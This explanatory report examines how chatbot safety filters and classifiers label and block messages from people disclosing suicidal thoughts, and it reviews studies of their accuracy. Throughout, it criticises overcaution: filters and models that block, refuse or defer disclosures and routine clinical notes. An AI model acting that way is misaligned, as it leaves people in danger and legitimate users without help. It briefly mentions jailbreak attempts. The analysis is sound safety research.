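# When safety filters treat a person at risk of suicide as a harmful prompt

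## What happens when someone tells a chatbot they want to die

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed messages using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing. People use them for homework and computer code, but also to talk about how they feel, and some write that they want to die. The companies that run chatbots also run safety filters, which are separate from the language model and can block messages and replies that contain dangerous material. These filters usually cover self-harm, along with hate, sexual content and violence. Many have only one label for self-harm, so a person who writes that they want to die can get the same "potentially harmful" flag as a person who wants dangerous instructions, even though the two need nearly opposite responses.

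*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. They had turned to AI mainly because they were afraid of burdening the people close to them, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control, rather than because care was out of reach.

A disclosure is a message in which someone reveals suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intention to act, whether or not they ask for anything. A method request asks how to carry out suicide or self-harm, whoever sends it and for whatever reason. A single message can be both. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosing suicidal thoughts and asking for instructions differ in what the sender is trying to communicate and in the appropriate reply.

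Suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, is passive when the person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to grade risk, puts a wish to be dead at level 1 and general thoughts of killing oneself at level 2. Active thoughts with some intention of acting on them are levels 4 and 5. A level describes the person's state only at the time of assessment. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, point out that the same sentence can indicate different degrees of risk depending on the person's plans, history and access to means, and that bereavement or intoxication can change the risk before any scheduled reassessment.

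### The path of a message

Products differ in the details, but the usual order is user message, input filter, chatbot model, output filter, and sometimes a later review.

When someone sends a message, the app usually passes it to the model along with the earlier turns of the conversation and often a system prompt, which contains standing instructions written by the company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations.

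The input filter checks the message before the model's reply reaches the user. Its main component is a guardrail classifier, usually a small model, that assigns the text to safety categories. If the score for self-harm passes a threshold, the classifier flags the message. The flag doesn't affect the conversation by itself. The company decides how the system responds to it, and companies have chosen quite differently.

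Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that other businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's documentation, it blocks a message that exceeds the severity threshold and returns an error naming the category of content. Developers can change these settings. Claude.ai responds to a flag by showing a banner with helplines and other crisis resources, and the conversation continues. A less noticeable option is to change the model. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to one it considers safer, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

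If no filter stops the message, the chatbot model produces a reply shaped largely by its training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Models now almost always respond to a plain disclosure by recommending human help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, opening each with a disclosure, and 99.7% of the first replies recommended outside help. They reached the models through a programming interface, with no system prompt and without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the figure may not match what people see in those apps.

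The output filter then checks the reply. Azure OpenAI applies the same rule to replies as to prompts. ChatGPT uses classifiers to detect and block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. The filter is meant to catch the model's mistakes. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its models' safety training could become less reliable in very long conversations, and that the filter had let through some replies it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

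Human reviewers may read a conversation after the chatbot has responded. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review for users who were planning to harm other people. A few weeks later it told parents that it might contact them if its systems and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can name someone for the company to notify. The company tries to complete these reviews in under an hour, which is quick for human review, but by then the person has already received a reply or an error.

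When one of these layers misses a person at risk, another may still respond. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker runs a suicide and self-harm classifier separately from the conversational model. Four of the six authors work for that maker, Slingshot AI. They took 20,000 real conversations, used a second AI system to pick out possible cases, and had clinicians read the ones the classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 conversations. In 77 of them, the model had still given the person crisis resources.

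A good model can make up for an input filter that misses a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but not for one that blocks it, because the model never receives the message.

### Blocks and refusals

When a filter blocks the message or the reply, the person sees an error or a fixed notice. In a refusal, the chatbot model processes the message and produces a reply that declines to engage or help. The two can look identical on the screen, with the same sentence about being unable to assist.

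A refusal is still a written reply to a particular message, so it can decline one part and answer another, acknowledge what the person said, offer a helpline or ask whether they are safe. A block has only the wording somebody prepared in advance. In Azure OpenAI, the error goes to the software of the business that built the app, and that business decides what to display, which might be a page of crisis lines or "something went wrong".

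A chatbot can also refuse in softer ways than saying "I can't help with that". Goel and colleagues counted a reply as a deferral, a type of refusal, when it gave a referral or a disclaimer in place of real engagement with what the person had written. They did not count a referral as a refusal if the rest of the reply engaged with the person's message. By that standard, a chatbot refuses when it answers a disclosure with only "please contact a crisis line".

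Anyone repairing a system needs to know whether the filter blocked a message or the model refused it, because neither retraining the model nor loosening the filter will fix a problem caused by the other. The distinction also limits what published tests can show. Anthropic, like Nepal and colleagues, tests its models without the system prompt to see their underlying tendencies. Such a test can find refusals but miss a block that happens only in the finished app.

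### Five messages

Five messages, lettered A to E, cover most cases. All of them concern self-harm, so a filter that checks only for that topic could flag every one.

- (A) A person writes that they wish they could go to sleep and not wake up. This is a disclosure of passive ideation, and the sender has asked for nothing. Krishnan and colleagues, one of whom is a psychiatrist who wrote their four-level severity scale, hold that someone at this level needs direct engagement, a safety plan (a short list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts, made together with the person) and scheduled follow-up. Treating the message as an emergency would overshoot.
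- (B) A person writes that they have decided to act tonight. This is a disclosure of active ideation with intent, and on the same scale it is a psychiatric emergency. The sender needs another human being, now.
- (C) A person in despair asks how to do it. The message is a disclosure and a method request together. The sender needs someone to respond to the despair, prompt assessment and distance from anything dangerous. They do not need the answer to their question.
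- (D) Someone asks for messages that would push a classmate to self-harm. The sender discloses nothing about themselves and is not asking for a method. They want help with abuse, and the right response is to refuse it. The person in danger is the classmate, who is not in the conversation.
- (E) A parent asks how to talk to a child who self-harms. The sender needs practical advice and perhaps the name of a local service. Stopping this message keeps help from two people. Anthropic deliberately includes such cases in its detection, so that someone who is trying to help a third party also sees the crisis resources.

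Whether a sender is in danger and whether giving them what they ask for would be dangerous are separate questions. A and B are in danger but make no harmful request, while D makes a harmful request with no sign of being at risk. C is in danger and also makes a harmful request, so C doesn't fit a scheme that sorts senders into people at risk (A and B), people with bad intentions (D) and false alarms (E). A system with one yes-or-no label cannot record that both are true of C.

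Krishnan and colleagues place contemplating methods and researching means one level above passive ideation, where they would move to prompt evaluation and counselling about access to means. On their scale, the person who sends C is in more danger than the person who sends A. Treating every method request as malicious therefore turns away somebody at higher risk, but giving people in despair whatever they ask for could help to kill them. The companies' stated policies try to separate withholding the method from helping the person. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions and, in the same reply, to steer the person toward something safer, while the app shows local crisis resources.

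In practice, C may also be split across several messages. Someone might write about despair in the evening and send only the bare question the next morning. Moderation services like those Krishnan and colleagues tested score one message at a time, and a novelist or a nurse might send the same question word for word. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. Anthropic concedes that even with the whole history available, a user's intentions are often "genuinely ambiguous".

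### How many people do this

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

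The two percentages measure different things. The share of users counts only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent. That would include Message B but probably not Message A, which is a passive wish with no plan. Message A does fall under the broader definition used for the share of messages, which is one in 2,000. The number of people who disclose any suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a week is therefore presumably higher than 1.2 million. Over a year it must be higher still, unless the same people come back every week.

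OpenAI got these numbers by running detection systems over real traffic, using written definitions that outside mental health experts had reviewed. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. As in screening for rare diseases, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than true cases when almost nobody has the condition. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Its post includes no error rate for the detector behind the 0.15%.

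In the Ash study, Stamatis and colleagues gave 600 randomly chosen conversations to clinicians who did not know how the software had scored them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1.0%). The AI system that had screened the same conversations flagged all six, plus five others that the clinicians rejected. Nearly half of its flags were therefore wrong, even though it had misjudged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations. If a detector with the same error rate screened 10,000 ChatGPT messages, of which five were real disclosures, going by OpenAI's estimate, it would raise about 84 false flags alongside the five true ones. OpenAI's own detector may well be more accurate, but this calculation explains why the company hedged.

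The 1.0% can't be compared directly with either of OpenAI's figures as a measure of how common disclosure is. It is a share of conversations, includes self-injury without suicidal intent, and comes from an app that people open to talk about their mental health. It is also based on only six cases, so the true share for Ash could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

Surveys avoid the detection problem by asking people directly, but their questions tend to be broader. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. The figure in the title covers all mental health advice, most of which presumably has nothing to do with suicide. In the journal article from the same survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 63.3% of the young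 people who had sought such advice said they had told nobody about it.

Automated counting misses some disclosures. One Ash user had worked out a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

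## How moderation systems label self-harm and what they do with the label

To train a guardrail classifier, a company or research group writes a taxonomy, which is a list of categories with definitions, and annotators use it to label the training examples. Most definitions of self-harm describe something a chatbot shouldn't write, and very few describe a person who may be in danger.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, coded 174 categories by what their definitions describe. The categories came from 17 taxonomies, nine belonging to deployed safety systems and eight to child-safety or research projects. Of the 174, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, such as planning fraud, and only 15 describe the user's own state or the effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to code, mostly because nobody had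 published a definition.

Egal and Taskin searched 174 categories for one that would cover a child telling a chatbot that an adult is hurting them, and found none. Their coding also covers suicide. They coded 15 of the categories as user state. Ten of these concern harm that the AI system might do, such as making a child emotionally dependent on it. Two concern personal information that the user gives away, and two don't specify a source of harm. The remaining one is OpenAI's category for people who express an intention to harm themselves. Ten of the 174 categories have suicide or self-harm in their names. Egal and Taskin coded eight of those as output, one as user state and one as undefined.

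Some of this coding is debatable. NVIDIA's Aegis taxonomy has a single suicide and self-harm category, which includes "expressions of self-harm intent" alongside encouragement and methods. Egal and Taskin coded it as output, although users are the ones who express such intent. They coded Azure's self-harm category from a one-sentence summary, while Microsoft's detailed version mentions wishes and personal experiences. So Aegis and Azure cover disclosures too, not only OpenAI's taxonomy. That doesn't help the person who makes a disclosure, because both put it in the same category as the material they are meant to stop.

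### OpenAI's three categories and one flag

OpenAI gives developers a free moderation endpoint, a service that takes a text and returns a verdict on it. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories, three of them for self-harm:

- **self-harm**: content that promotes, encourages or depicts it
- **self-harm/intent**: the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to
- **self-harm/instructions**: content that encourages someone to do it, or gives instructions or advice on how

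All three categories include suicide and eating disorders. Message B, from the person who has decided to act tonight, fits the intent category exactly. Message A doesn't, because wishing not to wake up isn't an intention to do anything. None of the three categories, read literally, covers passive ideation.

Each category gets a yes-or-no value and a score between 0 and 1, and several categories can be positive at once. The endpoint can therefore record both the danger to the sender of Message C and the dangerous request in it.

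The endpoint also returns an overall "flagged" value, which is true when the classifier labels the content "potentially harmful". OpenAI suggests using this value for a first-pass decision and then checking the categories. A developer who uses only "flagged" gets the same result for someone planning to die tonight as for someone who wants to push a classmate towards self-harm.

OpenAI describes the flag in the language of rule enforcement. It calls the category values violation flags, so the result for Message B means that its sender has violated self-harm/intent. The suggested uses include filtering content, sending it for review and intervening with the accounts that submit it. Intervening with accounts makes sense for spammers and harassers, but OpenAI makes no exception for people whose messages were flagged for intent.

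OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the classifier's main purpose is to help developers protect their users and shield their applications from harm. Blocking hate speech often does both, but when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, blocking the message may shield the application without protecting the user, who is the one in danger.

### Llama Guard's definition of a bad reply

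Llama Guard is a family of guardrail classifiers that Meta publishes for developers to run themselves. Versions 3 and 4 both define the suicide and self-harm category as "Responses that enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm". Because the definition covers only responses, a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts can't meet it.

Developers nevertheless use the category on users' messages, as Meta intends. In Meta's template, the developer fills in either "User" or "Agent", and the classifier checks that party's latest message against the same list of categories. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, gives the category codes on the second. Meta tells developers to leave out the chatbot's answer when checking a user's message, so the classifier has to apply a rule about replies before the chatbot has replied.

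There are at least two ways to do that. A message could count as unsafe if doing what it asks would produce a forbidden reply. C and D would be unsafe under this rule, while A and B, which ask for nothing, would be safe. Or a message could count as unsafe if it expresses approval of self-harm or an intention to do it, which would also make B unsafe. The category's wording doesn't specify which rule to use, so only tests can show which one a given version learned.

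Developers can rewrite the category descriptions or add a separate category for disclosures. With Meta's standard template, though, the verdict could list that category on its second line only if the first line read "unsafe".

The first Llama Guard handled this differently. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the chatbot. Users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them, so they made checking prompts and checking responses separate tasks. Under their suicide guideline, if a person expressed or implied an intention to harm themselves, any response without links to appropriate health resources was inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive".

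Under this rule, a reply consisting only of a helpline link is acceptable, but a warm reply that asks whether the person is safe is not. Goel and colleagues would find the link-only reply unacceptable because they count a bare referral as a form of refusal. Still, annotators can check for a link far more consistently than they can judge warmth, and leaving out a crisis resource could be a serious omission. The rule works as a minimum requirement, but a chatbot that did no more than meet it would answer every disclosure with the same line. The definition in Llama Guard 3 and 4 contains no such rule.

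The 2023 guideline also didn't specify whether the disclosure itself was safe. The classifier can't have learned much about such disclosures from its training data either. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts, of which 89 fell under suicide and self-harm. They kept a quarter of the dataset for testing, which would leave about 67 self-harm prompts for training. All the prompts were opening messages from an Anthropic dataset in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. People trying to do that presumably write more requests for methods than sincere disclosures.

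### MLCommons separates two users, then merges them

Llama Guard 4 takes its categories from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, which describes an early version of one benchmark, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) planned their test prompts around three imaginary users: a typical adult, a user intent on malicious activity, and a user at risk of harm, which in that version meant only suicide and self-harm. They added that few people are purely vulnerable or purely malicious, and that a prompt alone doesn't always reveal which kind of user wrote it.

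This is the clearest separation of the two kinds of sender in any of these systems. The description of the user at risk covers someone who means to harm themselves and therefore asks basic questions about how, as in Message C, but it doesn't mention a person who discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for nothing. The benchmark also tested only for unsafe responses, so a chatbot that refused every person at risk would have lost no marks. Vidgen and colleagues recognised that models might refuse acceptable messages, but they lacked the resources to measure it.

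The full version, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), no longer separates malicious users from vulnerable ones. It sorts its imaginary users by skill. "Naive" users ask outright, while "knowledgeable" users know a little about AI safety and invent a cover story. Both groups consist of "malicious or vulnerable users".

This merger does limited damage in a benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues instruct their annotators to "Evaluate the responses, not the prompts", and a reply that gives a suicide method is unacceptable whoever asked for it. Replies may describe suicide or give information about it, as long as they don't enable, encourage or endorse it. The team also warns that the taxonomy covers hazardous content in responses and was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm.

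When the same categories are used in an input filter, that instruction to annotators no longer applies. The filter evaluates only the prompt, but the right response depends on who sent it and why.

### How a label becomes a block in Azure

By default, a self-harm label in Azure OpenAI leads to a block in three steps.

The first step is a severity grade. Microsoft defines the self-harm category as language about physical actions intended to hurt one's body or kill oneself, and grades each text as safe, low, medium or high. For self-harm, the levels include:

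- **Low**: personal experiences related to self-harm, including seeking professional help. Microsoft's example is a person with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, who asks for advice.
- **Medium**: wishes, fantasies and personal experiences about self-harm or suicide, and also mockery of survivors and bullying that promotes self-harm.
- **High**: seeking or giving suicide methods, and glorifying suicide.

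The grades rank how objectionable a text is, not how much danger its writer is in. A message expressing a wish to die gets the same grade as one telling a stranger to kill themselves.

The second step compares the grade with a threshold. Microsoft's default threshold for self-harm is medium for both prompts and replies, so the filter blocks content graded medium or high and allows content graded low. The definitions of low and medium both include "personal experiences", so a message from someone describing their own suicidal thoughts may or may not be blocked, and the definitions include no criterion for deciding which. Asking for help seems to make a block less likely, which puts people who disclose suicidal thoughts without asking for anything at a disadvantage.

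In the third step, the system returns an error. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that crosses the threshold returns HTTP 400, the standard code for a faulty request. The accompanying advice is "Modify the prompt and try again." The error message in Microsoft's sample reads "The response was filtered", although the filter stopped the prompt, so there was no response. Microsoft also advises developers to plan for users who send filtered prompts "or otherwise misuse your application", which treats a person disclosing suicidal thoughts as someone misusing the application.

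Microsoft illustrates the blocking action with an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules. The classifier detects the attempt, and the input is "blocked from being sent to the model, halting the interaction". The action for self-harm has the same name and presumably works the same way.

Many apps display a model's reply in pieces as the model writes it. If the filter flags something partway through, Azure stops the reply there, and the person could be left with only part of an answer. If the filtering system is down, Azure lets the whole request through unfiltered, evidently because Microsoft prefers an unfiltered answer to none when its own system fails.

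Developers can change the settings, but Microsoft's current documentation appears to have the labels reversed. It lists "High" as the most restrictive setting, although that threshold flags only the most severe content and so blocks the least. An older Microsoft page, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, correctly states that "High" lets low and medium content through. A developer who trusted the newer label and chose "Low" as the least restrictive setting would block even Microsoft's own example of a bereaved person asking for advice.

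Azure also has a setting called "annotate", which reports the label and lets the message pass. Microsoft offers it for models but not for agents, which are AI systems that can also operate other software, such as to send a notification or look up a record. If a filter detects self-harm in an agent's conversation, the only available action is blocking. Turning detection off requires Microsoft's approval.

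### Two developers who ran into the filter

The restriction on agents is awkward because a developer would naturally build an agent to get help for someone. *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service* (Elhanafy, 2025), a post on Microsoft's public help forum, describes a medical agent running on GPT-4.1 that was supposed to recognise self-harm in what people wrote and respond by calling the developer's own tools. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the agent sometimes failed to call a tool as instructed, and sometimes the run ended incomplete.

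Some of these failures come from the model, since a model that ignores its instructions has received the message and responded badly. But Elhanafy accepted an anonymous user's reply that attributed the incomplete runs to the filter, which operates before and after the model and can't be fully disabled in the agent service.

The reply suggested checking each message before it reaches the agent. Safe messages go on as normal. If the check detects self-harm, the app skips the model, triggers the developer's tool directly and returns a neutral message. For the check, the reply recommended Azure Content Safety, which uses the same classification models as Microsoft's own filters. The same kind of classifier that had been producing errors could therefore be used to summon help by changing only the action attached to its label. The person would still be cut off from the conversation and get a prepared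 message instead.

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported a different problem a few days later. Müller's company was building software to transcribe and write up therapy sessions for psychologists and psychiatrists. The filter kept blocking routine clinical notes, including ones that recorded "no self-injury intentions". Müller had already turned the filter down as far as possible and applied for an exemption.

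A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the system can't inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. This explains why the system blocked the notes, but the moderator assumed that it should block real expressions of intent. A perfect classifier would have solved Müller's problem but not Elhanafy's, because the system would still block those expressions.

These two forum posts were written by people who had run into trouble, so they can't show how often such blocks happen. But in both cases, the blocks persisted after competent developers had noticed them and changed the settings. A developer who had never considered suicidal users would be running the stricter default settings.

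### Keeping the label and dropping the automatic block

OpenAI says developers who use its moderation endpoint should treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer can request the scores together with the chatbot's reply. The model then answers as usual, and the scores for both the user's message and the reply arrive with the answer. Any decision about a flag therefore comes after the model has responded to the person's disclosure.

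OpenAI also warns that a refusal or another careful response can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A good reply to a suicidal person usually has to mention suicide, so an app that automatically blocked every flagged reply could block supportive ones.

OpenAI lists human review among the uses of its flags, and Azure can annotate content without blocking it, so Egal and Taskin overstate what these products can do when they write that every classifier they audited produces a flag whose function is to block, filter or refuse. Their claim is closer to the truth when developers keep the default settings. OpenAI tells developers to have a policy but doesn't suggest one for the intent category, so a small company has to work out for itself what to show a person who intends to die.

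### Filtering only the reply

Another way to avoid blocking disclosures is to filter only the chatbot's replies. According to the Llama Guard 4 model card, an input filter catches unsafe content before the model responds, while an output filter lets the model try to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. Those tests covered safety in general. The case for output filtering is probably stronger for self-harm, because so many of the prompts an input filter would block come from people who need an answer.

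ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a free classifier that checks only the chatbot's side of a conversation. It flags encouragement of suicide or related self-harm, and instructions for suicide. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, released it jointly with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools. The classifier is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, and developers can adjust how readily it flags and use it alongside other filters.

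If this guardrail were the only filter, all five messages would reach the model. The model's answer to Message C would reach the person who sent it unless the answer contained the method or encouraged the act. A reply that withheld the method, acknowledged the despair and offered a helpline should pass, though a more general filter might block it because of its subject.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held back from training. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful replies caught, and 1 is perfect. Synthetic test examples tend to resemble synthetic training examples, so this score probably overstates how well the classifier works. It caught about 89% of the harmful replies in a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded replies. ROOST describes the release as a beta and lists real chatbot replies and longer conversations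 among the areas that still need work. The classifier judges one reply at a time, so it could miss encouragement that builds up over several replies.

Output-only filtering also relies heavily on the chatbot model. If the model answers Message B with a cold refusal, the reply contains no encouragement or instructions for the guardrail to flag. The guardrail also doesn't identify users in danger, so it can't prompt the app to show a crisis resource or alert a human reviewer. That requires a separate check of the user's message. Mila and ROOST plan to add input filters. The current version only detects bad replies, and they want future versions to propose safer ones too.

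### The five messages under two schemes

The table applies the OpenAI and Azure definitions to the five messages, and none of its entries is a test result. "By definition" means the published wording covers the message directly, and "inferred" means the wording leaves room for doubt. Real classifiers make mistakes, so their results could differ even from the entries marked "by definition".

| Message | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Azure OpenAI at the default threshold |
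|---|---|---|
| A: wishes not to wake up | Probably no flag, since the sender states no intention (inferred) | Blocked if the classifier reads it as a wish about suicide, otherwise passes (inferred) |
| B: has decided to act tonight | Flagged for intent (by definition) | Medium or above, blocked (inferred) |
| C: in despair, asks how | Probably flagged for instructions, and for intent if the sender states one (inferred) | High, blocked (by definition) |
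| D: wants messages to push a classmate to self-harm | Probably flagged for instructions, which includes encouragement (inferred) | Probably medium, blocked (inferred) |
| E: parent asks how to talk to a child who self-harms | Probably no flag (inferred) | Safe or low, passes (inferred) |

Message C may not fit OpenAI's self-harm instructions category, because the category covers content that gives instructions and C only asks for them. But questions apparently count, since OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example for its category on illicit acts, which has similar wording. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier detects the instructions category less well than the other self-harm categories.

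OpenAI's categories distinguish B, whose sender is in immediate danger, from D, whose sender is trying to endanger somebody else. A developer could write one rule that passes messages expressing intent to the chatbot and displays a helpline, and another that blocks requests for encouragement of self-harm. Azure probably gives B and D the same category and grade, and their senders the same error. A developer who raised Azure's threshold to let B through would also let D through, while C would remain blocked.

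Whether flagging Message A helps its sender depends on what the system does next. If the system blocks flagged messages, the sender is better off unflagged, because the message then reaches a model that will almost certainly recommend human help. If the system shows a banner with helplines, as Claude.ai does, an unflagged sender won't see it. A company that replaced its block with crisis resources would therefore also need to reconsider its definitions, because a narrow category that had kept people with passive ideation from being blocked would now keep them from seeing the banner.

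## How well classifiers separate distress, danger and harmful requests

In published tests, classifiers are fairly good at detecting that a message concerns suicide but much worse at grading how much danger the writer is in. None of the main tests measured whether classifiers can tell a person in danger from a person making a harmful request.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people at risk but also flags more harmless messages. Researchers describe this trade-off with two rates. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of risky messages that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of messages without the risk that it flags.

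Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be low even when recall is high and the false positive rate is low. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are risky, and a classifier flags nine of those 10 and nine of the 90 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, but its precision is only 50%.

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high. For a classifier that sorts messages into several levels, macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

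### Grading the danger

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's moderation endpoint could reproduce a psychiatrist's judgment of severity. Over one week in May 2026 they collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, the psychiatrist on the team, read every post and assigned it to one of four levels:

- Indicator (127 posts): mentions suicide without any sign that the writer is at risk, for example out of concern for somebody else.
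- Ideation (54 posts): passive thoughts of death or serious distress, with no plan.
- Behavior (123 posts): active thoughts along with signs such as considering methods or having access to means.
- Attempt (212 posts): a past or imminent attempt, or another acute crisis.

A classifier that assigned every post to the Attempt level would be right 41% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.15. Its F1 would be 0.58 for that level and zero for the other three.

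The endpoint returns scores rather than levels, so the team converted the scores to levels. The conversion with the best macro F1 took a weighted sum of the three self-harm scores and split it into levels at three thresholds. For comparison, the team gave several general-purpose language models a prompt, written by Kim, that defined each level by clinical criteria, such as whether the person has a plan.

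The endpoint reached a macro F1 of 0.395, against 0.562 for the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% confidence intervals (0.354 to 0.439 and 0.519 to 0.599) don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which posts the team collected. Haiku's result isn't strong either, as it put only 59% of the posts at the right level.

Many of the endpoint's errors overstated the danger. It rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. A message like Message A, whose sender wishes not to wake up, could therefore get the same rating as Message B, whose sender has decided to act tonight. Krishnan and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see too many false emergencies begin to miss real ones.

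They also report that the endpoint separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones with an F1 of 0.860. This is only a modest improvement on a rule that called every post severe, which would score 0.79 because the upper levels contain 335 of the 516 posts. GPT-4o, with Kim's prompt, scored 0.724, which is worse than that rule.

The endpoint did worse on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which expressed ordinary feelings and didn't mention suicide. On the same split between upper and lower levels, its F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to exaggerated grades for the milder sentences, but the endpoint must also have missed some of the 135 severe ones. If it had caught them all, its F1 would have been at least 0.50, however many milder sentences it flagged.

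The endpoint's score for self-harm instructions hardly varied with severity, so it is little use for judging how much danger someone is in. This makes sense, because the category concerns dangerous content and not the writer's state. Kim's labels record how severe a post is but not whether the writer asked for anything, so the study can't show whether the endpoint would distinguish Message C, in which a person in despair asks for a method, from Message B.

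### How far to trust the comparison

Kim defined the levels, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the prompt that beat the endpoint. He finished the definitions and the prompt before labelling any posts, so he couldn't have adjusted the prompt to fit the labels. Still, the prompt had an advantage because the person who wrote it also decided which labels were correct. Two other psychiatrists labelled a sample of 20 posts, and no two raters differed by more than one level. That is good evidence that other clinicians can follow Kim's definitions, but it doesn't show that a different team would have drawn the same boundaries between levels.

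The team set the endpoint's thresholds by hand after looking at how its scores were distributed. Better thresholds might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because the scores for neighbouring levels overlap heavily.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the clinical definitions, because the endpoint received none and is a different kind of system from a language model. Measuring that effect would require giving the same language models a prompt without definitions, which Krishnan and colleagues say is the first thing they would add.

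Using a more powerful model, Claude Fable 5, did not help. It scored 0.520 and cost nearly seven times as much as Haiku. Asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 on the Reddit posts to 0.435 but raised its accuracy on the clinician's short sentences from 72% to 77%. People write both long and short messages to chatbots, so these results don't establish whether a company should use reasoning to classify them.

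Haiku cost about a dollar per thousand posts and took half a second per post, while the endpoint is free and took less than half as long. A company might not want to pay that for every message it receives, but it could more easily afford to have Haiku grade only the messages that a cheaper classifier had already flagged.

### Finding danger in a therapy conversation

Most of the painful things people say in therapy are not emergencies. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of classifiers that Sword Health, a digital health company, built for therapy conversations. The classifiers label each user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A message about depression or past trauma counts as safe if it contains no sign of imminent risk.

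To make a test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages, from 67 conversations. When each classifier's threshold was set so that it caught 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model flagged 3.1% of the safe ones and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 6.6%. A much smaller version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 71%, which would make it useless in a therapy app.

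Every classifier received MindGuard's category definitions, so the 6.6% doesn't measure how Llama Guard performs with its own self-harm category. The comparison probably also favours MindGuard, since Sword Health had trained it on those definitions and the other classifiers received them only in a prompt.

Only 3.7% of the messages (about 42) were unsafe, and roughly half of those concerned self-harm. Detecting one more or one fewer unsafe message changes recall by more than two percentage points. The false positive rates were measured on about 1,092 safe messages, but they also depend on the threshold for 90% recall, which is determined by the scores of the four or five unsafe messages that were hardest to catch. If those few messages had been different, the threshold and both false positive rates could have changed.

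The published rates also combine self-harm with harm to others. A classifier could mistake every suicidal patient for a violent one without its rates getting worse, although the two kinds of patient need very different responses.

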